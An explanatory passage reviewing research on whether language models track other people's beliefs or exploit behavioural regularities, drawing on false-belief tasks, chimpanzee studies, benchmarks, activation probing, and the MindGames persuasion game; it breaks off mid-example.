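# Whether language models model other minds or exploit behavioural regularities in social tasks

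## What separates modelling a mind from knowing how people behave?

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. People use it to persuade others, though they can also persuade without it. Suppose Anna and Ben each want a friend to vote for a new tram line. Anna asks her friend what he has heard about the plan and what matters to him. She learns that he dreads the noise and has never seen the noise measurements, so she shows them to him. Ben asks nothing and talks for twenty minutes about cost, jobs, air quality, house prices and trams in other cities, mentioning the noise measurements along the way. Either of them may get the vote. Anna would get it by working out what her friend believed and cared about, and Ben by relying on the fact that a long argument with many points persuades most people.

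It is also unclear whether language models work like Anna or like Ben. These are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing or a conversation. Some of the newest are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Language models answer many questions about other people's beliefs correctly, and in experiments they have changed people's minds about policies and conspiracy theories, but these successes don't settle how they work. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that people already use such models as teachers, therapists and companions, where the good or harm they do depends on how well they interpret a user's state of mind and respond to it.

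### Sally's marble

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with a short story known as the false-belief task, which goes back to work by Wimmer and Perner in 1983 and Baron-Cohen and colleagues in 1985. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, someone moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? Her belief no longer matches the marble's location, so anyone who predicts her search from where the marble really is will wrongly answer "the box." The right answer, the basket, seems to require keeping track of Sally's belief as well as the facts.

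Answering "the basket" does not strictly require representing what Sally thinks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child or a machine that has learned the rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it" will give the same answer. The rule predicts where Sally will go using only where she last saw the marble.

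Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, make the same point with a man called Harold, who usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot, and his friend Grace has to predict where he will go. She could reason that he believes the truck is still in the north lot, and that he will go there because he wants Lebanese food. Or she could have watched him for months and noticed that he goes to the last place he saw the truck. She predicts "north" either way, but the two methods differ in unfamiliar situations. If Harold reaches the north lot and finds no truck, Grace's months of observation may be enough to predict his reaction. If he finds a gorilla there, or his grandmother, those observations will not be enough because she has never seen that happen, but some understanding of what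 he believes and wants would still help her predict what he does.

The marble rule is brittle in the same way. Suppose someone phones Sally and tells her that the marble is in the box. The rule still predicts that she will look in the basket. One can add a rule for what people do when they hear news, and another for when they distrust the caller. Each added rule works, but only someone who has seen cases of that kind can supply it. A person who models Sally's beliefs would treat the call as one more thing that can change them.

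*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to write down a model of a mind, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of probabilities, and in the simplest case a node for belief and a node for desire both feed into a node for action. One can compute the likely action from the belief and desire, or work backwards from the action to what the agent probably believed and wanted. Chandra and colleagues think a single network is too small to count as a theory of mind, since its nodes are fixed and it covers only one situation. They propose something closer to a small programming language. Unlike a list of rules about where people look, this language has terms such as "knows" and "wants" that combine to describe any number of people in any number of situations.

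### The dispute over chimpanzees

Researchers who study animal behaviour debated this question long before it could be asked about machines. In 1978, Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Chimpanzees cannot answer spoken questions about what someone believes, so experimenters have to watch what they do. Hare, Call and Tomasello placed a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room, with food in one of two cups between them, and gave the subordinate a head start. When only the subordinate had watched the experimenter put the food in the cup, it frequently went for the food. It was less likely to do so when the dominant had watched too. The subordinate appeared to be taking account of what the dominant knew.

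Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, denied that this follows. They argued that chimpanzees probably form abstract categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that has seen many pursed lips and much bristling hair forms the category "threat display" and has a good idea of what comes next. A mind-reading subordinate would reason that the dominant was facing the food, so he saw it, so he knows where it is, so he will go after it. Without the two middle steps, the reasoning becomes "he was facing the food, so he will go after it", which produces the same behaviour. The mind-reading chimpanzee needs those outer steps anyway, because it cannot observe knowledge and has to infer it from something the dominant did. The category of behaviour could therefore already explain whatever mind-reading would explain.

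This is also why Povinelli and Vonk did not expect better controls to help. In one of Hare and colleagues' controls, a dominant chimpanzee, whom Povinelli and Vonk call Joe, watched the food being hidden, and then a different dominant, Mary, appeared at the door. A subordinate that is bolder with Mary might understand that she, unlike Joe, does not know where the food is, but it could equally have noticed only that Joe was present and facing the food and Mary was not.

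The argument is more careful than the old behaviourist one. Povinelli and Vonk agreed that chimpanzees have mental representations, and did not claim that the animals run on chains of stimulus and response. They also disputed the claim, made by defenders of mind-reading, that a single idea of "knowing" is simpler than a separate link for every behaviour. If a mind-reader must also have the behavioural categories, then adding mental states makes the account more complex. Four years later Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling ...*, reported that researchers still disagreed about whether animals understand anything of one another's minds, and even about what such an understanding would be in a creature without language. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's answer to Premack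 and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which was a definite yes if the phrase is read broadly, and perhaps no if it means an understanding of false beliefs.

Once a result is known, someone can nearly always write a behaviour rule that fits it, but the result doesn't test a rule that nobody stated beforehand. Povinelli and Vonk limited their claim to the chimpanzee data then available, and accepted that one could imagine data that mental states would explain more simply. *Snipping or Editing?* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Sober for getting such data. Researchers would give the same animals two different tasks, such as stealing food through a see-through or an opaque tunnel and a similar theft using trapdoors. If one representation of what the competitor can see guides behaviour in both tasks, animals that succeed in one should tend to succeed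 in the other. There is no particular reason to expect this if each task has its own rule.

### Buckets, barriers and goggles

Povinelli and Vonk also described an experiment that would have changed their minds. Adapting a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, they imagined a chimpanzee playing with two buckets, a blue one that she can see through when it is over her head and a red one that leaves her in total darkness. Then, for the first time, she meets people wearing these buckets and has to beg one of them for food. If she gestures to the person in the blue bucket, she must be applying her own experience to someone else, because she has never seen how people wearing the buckets behave. The test works only if the cue (here, the colour) is arbitrary and the subject has never seen others act in connection with it. Researchers call this design the goggles test.

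In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined it with a false-belief task for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first met a white cloth barrier at close range. The cloth was opaque for about half of them and see-through for the others, but the two barriers looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video. A man sees an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, and then he goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the watching ape looks.

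An ape that takes the man to have seen everything has no reason to expect him at either box. An ape that takes him to have seen nothing should expect him at the original one. Kano and colleagues scored each ape as follows:

(time looking at the original box − time looking at the other box) / (total time looking at the two)

The apes that had found the barrier opaque favoured the original box (p = 0.019), those that had seen through it showed no significant preference (p = 0.42), and the two groups differed from each other (p = 0.033). The rule that agents search where they last saw an object cannot easily explain this difference, since both groups watched the man do exactly the same things. But the result is fragile. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, their first looks did not differ between the groups, and researchers who tried this version of the looking test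 on human infants and adults have had trouble reproducing its results. The result does agree with what Kano's group had previously found in apes.

Other experiments with this logic have had mixed results. Kano and colleagues report that 18-month-old infants passed a version with real and trick blindfolds, and that chimpanzees passed one when they competed for food but failed when they had to beg for it. Dogs failed in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, found that ravens that hear another raven guard their food stores when a peephole is open, but not when it is closed. The ravens could not see another bird, so they were not reacting to its gaze.

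A sceptic can still reply that the apes learned a physical fact, whether the cloth blocks a line of sight, and then applied an old rule about how agents behave when their view is blocked. Kano and colleagues concede that their experiment does not exclude this. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* sets out a stricter design, with two telescopes inside a device that can make objects invisible. Both telescopes have transparent lenses, so nothing blocks the view through either, but a particular object disappears when viewed through one of them. Apperly and Butterfill have argued for a position between rules and full belief, in which infants, and adults when they are being quick, track something simpler than beliefs, roughly the last place where an agent encountered an object. That would be enough for stories in which an object changes place, but it should fail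 when the agent is mistaken about what the object is.

So a well-designed self-experience test can rule out simple behaviour rules, but not more elaborate ones. The test is also hard to apply to a language model. Training text is full of people behind walls, wearing blindfolds or out of the room, so it is difficult to find a cue that the text doesn't already link to other people's behaviour. The model has also never worn a blindfold, so it has no experience of its own to extend to others.

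### Predicting, planning and habit

Ho, Saxe and Cushman suggest another place to look. Prediction, they argue, is only half of what theory of mind is for, and people also use it to plan changes in what others think and do. Suppose that Grace wants Harold to find the truck in the south lot. Suppose too that Harold uses the south door of the building only when he knows that the truck is in the south lot. Someone who sees him leave by that door can safely bet that he is heading south. But if Grace talks him into using the south door today, he will walk out, turn round and go north, because he still believes that the truck is there. In the notation of causal inference,

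P(goes south | uses south door) is high, while P(goes south | do(uses south door)) is low,

where "do" marks that somebody has brought the thing about and has not merely observed it. A model of correlations contains only the first of these quantities, and a planner needs the second. Grace does better to get Harold to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck, because that changes the belief that is sending him north.

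Planning can also produce actions that could not be inferred from records of past behaviour. If Grace wants Harold, but not their officemate Luke, to find the Lebanese food truck, she can announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt. People have rarely found food trucks because of remarks about T-shirts, so a model built on correlations would be unlikely to produce this plan.

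Habits can work without either kind of model. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may start using it more often without thinking about why it works. Ben's twenty minutes on the tram line could be a similar habit, a way of talking that has worked before. Ho and colleagues think that habits underlie much of what people do to influence one another, and that people resort to planning when a goal or an obstacle is new. Planning takes a lot of effort because people have to imagine several possible moves, keep them in mind and compare them.

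Moore and colleagues turned these distinctions into the main terms now used in research on language models. Causal theory of mind is an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. Associative theory of mind predicts behaviour from the cues that usually accompany it, as the rule about Sally does. Planning theory of mind uses causal theory of mind during an interaction to plan changes in another agent's mental states.

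The words "in the middle of an interaction" distinguish a participant from a spectator. A person who answers a question about Sally is a spectator, because he cannot affect her and the story contains every fact he needs. A participant has to decide what to find out, and his own words change the situation he is trying to understand. Taking part is not enough, since a child can help an experimenter open the right box without any causal understanding of what the experimenter believes. Explaining why a character in a story bluffed requires causal reasoning, but the person explaining is still a spectator. Persuasion can require both participation and causal reasoning. To talk somebody into a vegan diet, it helps to know whether she cares about animals or the climate, or spends her evenings cooking, and the persuader may have to ask. Moore and colleagues therefore used persuasion in their MindGames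 experiments, where persuaders chose which facts to reveal to talk a listener into one of three policy proposals.

### Where the two hypotheses come apart

Anna and Ben both do well in an open conversation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove whatever makes Ben's method work. One way is to have the friend reveal what he knows and values only when asked. Another is to set up the problem so that extra facts can backfire. If Ben also mentions that a new bus route would be even quieter, the friend may end up voting for buses. An experimenter can also change the names, objects and phrasing of a problem while keeping everyone's beliefs and desires the same.

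| Change to the situation | If the speaker models the listener's mind | If the speaker relies on regularities in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker cannot see what the listener knows and values | Finds out, then chooses facts to fit | Says much the same as before, and succeeds only where one message suits nearly everyone |
| The listener answers questions but volunteers nothing | Asks, and uses the answers | Argues without the missing information |
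| Too much disclosure helps a rival option | Holds back the facts that favour the rival | Discloses those as well, and often loses |
| The surface wording changes, but beliefs and desires do not | Responds as before | Goes wrong where the new wording no longer resembles familiar cases |

No single row is decisive. A salesman may open every conversation with "What do you already know about this?" out of habit, so a question counts as evidence only if the answer changes what he says next. A system may also do some of both. Ho and colleagues suppose that people do, using correlations and habits in everyday dealings and theory of mind in new situations. A language model that did the same could look like Anna on an unfamiliar problem and like Ben on one that its training text had covered many times.

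## Do language models keep track of what others believe?

The false-belief task about Sally's marble appears in so many textbooks and articles that a language model could answer it correctly from memory. Researchers still tried false-belief tasks on models, and in February 2023 Michal Kosinski argued from the results that theory of mind may have emerged in the models spontaneously. Later that month Tomer Ullman replied with a set of small alterations to the tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, passed the usual tasks but failed after changes that seem trivial to people. One change makes the container see-through, so a misleading label should fool nobody. A model that still expects the character to believe the label is responding to the type of story and ignoring the fact that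 the character can see inside.

Larger sets of tests gave mixed results. In 2023, van Duijn and others compared eleven models with children aged seven to ten and found that most of the models did worse than the children on some tasks. A year later, Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level on stories about what one person thinks another person thinks. James Strachan and colleagues also found that models can solve some tasks of this sort, but Natalie Shapira and colleagues found that small changes easily made them fail. The title of Shapira's paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioner. A model might similarly use patterns in its training text as a shortcut.

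It is also unclear what a pass or a failure measures. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 that a theory-of-mind task should meet two requirements. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and a simpler process must not be enough to pass. The false-belief story meets the first requirement but not the second, as the rule about Sally shows.

### What the statistics of language can explain

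In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) use the task to ask the narrower question of how well a learner can do using only the distribution of words in text. Language models learn from that distribution, so their answers give some indication. If people respond to something the models miss, then language statistics, at least as these models have learned them, do not fully explain people's responses.

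They tested 41 models whose weights are public, using 192 short passages. In each passage one character, say John, puts a book in a box, and a second character moves it to a basket. John either sees this happen or is away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, which is either "John thinks the book is in the ..." or "John looks for the book in the ...". The passages also varied in which place they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, so that a model could not do well just by repeating the most recent one. For every passage the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two endings:

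log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

The result should be positive when John was away and negative when he was watching.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what John had seen, and always in the right direction. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did best, getting 74.5% of the passages right. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. For comparison, 613 people who had each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time. Model accuracy rose by roughly eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training to follow instructions made a clear difference.

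Trott and colleagues then tried to predict the human answers from each model's log odds. Adding whether John had seen the move improved the predictions a great deal for all 41 models, so the log odds did not capture everything that people were responding to.

People and models both leaned further towards the box when the verb in the last sentence was "thinks" rather than "looks", and the human effect fell in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb may be responsible, because "thinks", unlike "knows", often introduces something doubtful or false, and a learner can pick up that association from text. The models fell short of people in tracking whether John saw the book move, which no single word marks and a reader has to work out from who was where and when.

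That looks like the difference between associative and causal theory of mind, but the study does not show that people do better because they reason about beliefs. Trott and colleagues leave open whether the human advantage comes from social life, experience of the physical world or something innate. The 14 successful models do not need a concept of belief either, since the rule about Sally would produce the same sensitivity. The sample left out the leading closed models, and the main test did not let models reason before completing the sentence.

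### Reasoning models and altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude) and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Every model answered the standard Sally task perfectly, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the version about what one character thinks another believes. To test how robust this performance was, they wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because his stories are online and may be in the models' training data.

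In one of the new stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. It corrected itself when the experimenters asked why. With its reasoning on, Claude got full marks on this story and on all but two of the others.

Nearly all the models did badly on those two scenarios. In the first, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and also leaves, and then Adu comes back into the room. Because the flower is in plain view, de Haan and colleagues expected models to answer that Adu will look for it on the suitcase, but every model got this wrong. In the second, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned at least half marks. GPT-5 also scored zero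 on a question about a driver who cannot read a road sign.

De Haan and colleagues think that these two stories are hard because they require picturing the room. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase story suggests that it may instead apply the usual solution to any story with the usual structure. The summary describes the story as a "classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will go to the chest. The expected answer is also open to dispute. The story states that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, so a reader could take the question to be about the moment before he looks around. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers that would show how people read it.

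Results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, reprinted by de Haan and colleagues, better fit the idea of a learned pattern. The results come from a reworded false-belief benchmark in which some characters are mistaken about where an object is and others are right.

| Model | Correct when the character is mistaken | Correct when the character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
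| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o seems to lean towards answering with the object's real location. The high scores of o1-preview and o3-mini in the middle column look less impressive given their scores in the last column, because a model that treated nearly every character as mistaken would produce the same pattern. For o3-mini, the average of the two columns is 64.0% at both low and high effort, so the extra reasoning moved its errors from one kind of story to the other without reducing them. The same did not happen with o1, a close relative of o1-preview, whose score on characters who were right rose from 37% to 49% when it reasoned for longer.

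Reasoning helped more clearly on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. Its strictest score requires a model to answer a whole set of questions about a conversation correctly, and o1-preview reached 44.4% on it, against 11.1% for GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than adding a new kind of theory of mind. That is plausible, but their main comparison, Claude with and without reasoning, cannot show what the model could do before its reasoning training. The table suggests a further doubt, since a model can give the false-belief answer more reliably without following who saw what more reliably.

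### Playing against an opponent

A model that answers questions about John or Adu takes no part in the events it is asked about. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play two repeated games and compared them with people who had played the same games.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and allowed for how its own choices would affect what the employee expected. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model earned much less and hardly ever chose to work (1.4% of rounds for DeepSeek's model).

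The researchers then changed the prompt so that the model had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned more, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were about at chance and Gemini's were below chance, yet both models earned more. Some of the improvement may have come from varying their moves more, since the groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

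The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names, played against three kinds of opponent. The simplest did not reason about the other player, the next formed expectations about the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player forming expectations about its moves. To do well, a player has to think one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did best against the most sophisticated one, where people did worst. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategic thinking to the choices. By that measure, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to every opponent, while for people this adjustment was clear only against the simplest.

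This is better evidence than a story can give that a model adapts to whoever it is dealing with, but it is still weak evidence that the model represents other minds. GPT-5 saw a list of the last ten rounds before each move, whereas the human players had to remember them. The opponents were algorithms, and a player can beat an algorithm by finding the regularity in a list of moves, without attributing any beliefs to it. A formula with a term for "second-order belief" may still fit that player's choices very well. In the inspection game, the best-fitting formula for GPT-5 matched its earnings but not how often it switched. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study the mechanism because the companies do not release the models' inner workings.

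### Reading a belief from a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the mechanism directly. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this is necessary because behavioural tests do not reveal how a model represents mental states. In support, they cite a 2025 re-evaluation of such tests by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman.

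At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. In a probing study, researchers train a simple classifier to predict some fact from these activations. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. In a causal intervention, researchers test whether the model uses that information by changing the activations and observing the effect on its answer.

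Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did both with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. After the story comes a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Each statement has two labels, one for whether it is true from the point of view of an all-knowing observer and one for whether it is true from Noor's. When Noor misses the swap, the labels differ. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe of the form

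ŷ = σ(xW + b),

where x is the head's activations at the last token, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability that the statement is true from the chosen point of view.

Many heads carried information about the observer's point of view. Most probes for Noor's point of view did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Yet Mistral answered only 33% of the questions correctly when the character held a false belief, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It answered 95% correctly when the character had seen the change. The model's activations distinguished what Noor believed from what was true, but when her belief was false, its answers mostly matched what was true.

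Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along different directions while the model was answering. A push in a random direction left the false-belief score at 33%, and a push along the direction that a probe had used to read the character's belief left it at 30%. A push along a direction from a probe trained on both labels together, which stood for "true for the character, false for the observer", doubled the score to 66%, while the score for characters who had seen the change fell from 95% to 85%. This push did more than swap one kind of error for another, because the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

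The middle result is a reason to be cautious about probes. A classifier could read the character's belief along a certain direction, but pushing along that direction barely changed the answers. Prakash and colleagues mention proposed criteria for calling something inside a model a belief. These include use as well as accuracy, and a probe tests only accuracy. The successful push shows that activations of this kind can affect the answer, but not that the model relies on them without a push. Mistral's 33% suggests that it mostly didn't.

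### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash and colleagues went further and traced how a model carries a character's belief from the story to its answer. In a story like theirs, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "coffee". For Bob, it is "unknown", unless the story says that he can observe what Carla does. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, and used 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

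Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, stays beside something that may be useful later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the owner's half of a numbered ticket to the half pinned to the coat. The reference information consists of what they call ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story.

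For the question about Carla and her cup, the steps in Llama are these:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Carla and the cup carry their ordering IDs, "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of both IDs sit at the token "coffee", beside coffee's own ID, "second drink". This ties the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 copies of their IDs have reached the last token of the prompt. They match the copies stored at "coffee" and bring back the ID "second drink".
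4. The last token holds "second drink" in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56 the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

The evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another. Suppose one story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer to its question is coffee. The other story has its characters in the opposite order and contains new drinks, and its right answer is tea, which it mentions first. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations encoded the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the coffee story. The copied activations must have encoded something like "the first drink", which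 the model then looked up in the coffee story. A loose association between names and drinks would hardly produce this answer.

Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model assigns that sentence its own ID in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, the model uses a copy of this ID to bring information about Carla into the question and answer tokens. When the researchers copied the activations of such a sentence into a story in which one character could not see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but their results are consistent with it being the ordering ID of the observed character.

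Llama has an orderly method for these stories that is not tied to particular names or drinks. Prakash and colleagues asked whether models solve such tasks systematically or by superficial statistical association, and they have a good case that Llama solves these stories systematically. But a systematic method can still be a rule about behaviour. In the basic stories nobody tampers with anyone else's drink, so a character is either right about a container or knows nothing about it. The answer to a question about Carla's belief therefore depends only on who filled what. The story also states who can see whom, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" for a character who is unaware. To get Bob's answer right, the model needs only the rule that whoever can observe Carla knows what she did.

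Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in two other models and in stories from BigToM, the collection that includes Noor and her milk, where characters do hold false beliefs. The lookbacks are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one template. However, the researchers used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so their findings don't explain why it sometimes fails.

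### Machinery shared with other tasks

Keeping track of who did what to which object is useful for much more than understanding false beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that support theory of mind also support pragmatics, the understanding of what people mean beyond what they literally say. Across 48 open models, scores on the two kinds of task rose together (r = 0.68). A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on tests of grammar and simple inference between sentences did. Sober's proposal for testing animals on two tasks followed the same logic. But the correlation would also appear if some models were better at everything, and controlling for language ability only partly addresses that possibility.

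Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a technique from brain imaging to look inside 20 of the models. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. The question is where he will look first. A matching story describes a printed bus schedule that still shows the old departure time. Both stories involve an outdated record, but only in the first is that record someone's belief. The researchers found the units whose activations differed most between such pairs, at most 1% of the units in a model, and set those activations to zero.

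When the researchers zeroed the units they had chosen, scores on theory of mind and pragmatics fell by 0.25 and 0.30 on the scale of their statistical analysis. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than when they zeroed the same number of units that hardly responded to the difference. The extra damage appeared with only three of their eight methods of choosing units. Scores on the general language tests did not clearly fall, but it was also unclear whether pragmatics was damaged more than language.

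Some of the models were also tested on analogies and on entity tracking, which requires remembering which objects are where. Losing the selected units hurt entity tracking about as much as theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for a shared "social world model" as suggestive, and say that the shared part may include entity tracking. The lookbacks in Llama also suggest an overlap with entity tracking, since ordering IDs would work just as well for a story about boxes that involves no beliefs. People presumably need this kind of tracking too when they follow Sally's marble, so finding it in a model does not rule out a richer understanding as well. But it means that damage to a "theory-of-mind network" cannot by itself show that the network is about minds.

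### From a character to a listener

Even if a model tracks Noor's belief and uses it to answer, it may not keep track of what its user believes, which is harder in several ways. What Noor saw is stated in the story, but users seldom list what they know, so a model has to infer it from their wording and mistakes, or ask. Noor's belief stays the same while the model answers, but a user's belief can change from one sentence of an explanation to the next. The test question is also explicitly about Noor's belief, whereas a user who asks how to treat a burn doesn't prompt the model to consider what she may have got wrong.

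A model might therefore have all the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe and never use them to track what the person it is talking to believes. In the games that Sohail and colleagues set up, GPT-5 responded to an opponent, but outside researchers cannot inspect its activations to see what it represented about that opponent. Researchers can inspect the activations of Mistral and Llama, but the experiments on those models involved the beliefs of characters in a story.

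The same methods could be used on a conversation. Researchers could record a model's activations while experts and beginners ask it for the same explanation, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe would be weak evidence that the model represents what the user knows, because it might be detecting only that beginners use fewer technical terms. It would be better evidence if pushing the activations towards "beginner" produced a simpler explanation, but the associative account could also explain this. Simple questions tend to be followed by simple answers in training text, and a model can learn this without representing what anybody knows.

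A more demanding experiment would keep the user's final question the same and vary only what she has had a chance to learn. For example, two conversations could end with the same question about a train whose departure time changed on Tuesday. In the first, the user has mentioned that she last checked the timetable on Monday, and in the second, on Wednesday. A model that keeps track of her knowledge should point out the change in the first conversation but would not need to in the second. If researchers swapped the relevant activations between the two, and the model then gave the warning in the second conversation instead of the first, that would be evidence that it was using a representation of what this user knows. The model might still have learned only a rule about people who check timetables before a change, so the experiment would have to work for other kinds of knowledge as well.

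## Can a model find out what its listener does not know?

The user in the train example mentions when she last checked the timetable, but when people leave such things unsaid, a speaker has to ask. Moore and colleagues built their persuasion game, MindGames, so that a player who doesn't ask will usually lose. One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. To win, the persuader has to tell the target some facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knows and what it values.

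### How the game works

Each game has a theme, such as AI policy, ocean energy or whether a school should stop serving meat. Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes. In the AI policy games these are safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of the resulting facts, while the target is missing four of them.

The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and it scores a proposal by adding up the effects it knows about:

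score = sum over the three attributes of (value × effect)

The value is +1 for an attribute the target likes, −1 for one it dislikes and 0 for one it is indifferent to. The effect is +1 if the proposal raises the attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it does neither. An effect the target doesn't know about also counts as 0. The target picks the proposal with the highest score. If proposals tie, it picks whichever of them it preferred first.

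Moore and colleagues used a computer program to find combinations of values, effects and missing facts that require the persuader to choose which facts to disclose. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target starts out preferring C. If the target learns two particular facts out of the four it is missing, it switches to A. If it learns all four, it chooses B, a third proposal included to stop a persuader from winning simply by disclosing everything. The program produced 10,000 such combinations, and the researchers drew 100 at random for the experiment.

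The persuader writes first and has eight messages of at most 300 characters each. The target's choice after the last message decides the game. The instructions tell the persuader that the target may not know everything about the proposals, may have any set of preferences, and may change its mind if it learns certain facts.

In this section's version of the game, the target is a program called the rational bot. GPT-4o labels the disclosures (statements of one effect of one proposal) and appeals (questions about what the target knows or values) in each of the persuader's messages. The bot then sends a scripted reply that repeats any disclosed facts and answers any questions truthfully. If a message contains neither, the bot replies that it is a perfectly rational agent and will answer questions about what it knows or likes. It never volunteers anything else. The bot accepts the facts it is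 given and infers nothing from the persuader's choice of which to disclose. Only a new fact can change its choice, so flattery and urgency have no effect, and the persuader cannot plant false facts.

There are two conditions. In REVEALED, the persuader sees the target's values and the facts the target already knows, so it can win with a single message. In HIDDEN, it sees neither and has to find out about the target first, unless it picks the right facts by luck.

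### A worked example

In an invented game, the persuader wants proposal A rather than B or C. A raises safety, B raises safety and speed, and C lowers safety but raises speed. The proposals have no other effects. The target values safety, speed and trust equally. It knows that C raises speed, and it knows the four cases in which a proposal has no effect on one of these. It doesn't know that A and B raise safety, that C lowers it, or that B raises speed.

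The table shows how this target would choose, next to a second target that knows the same facts but dislikes safety.

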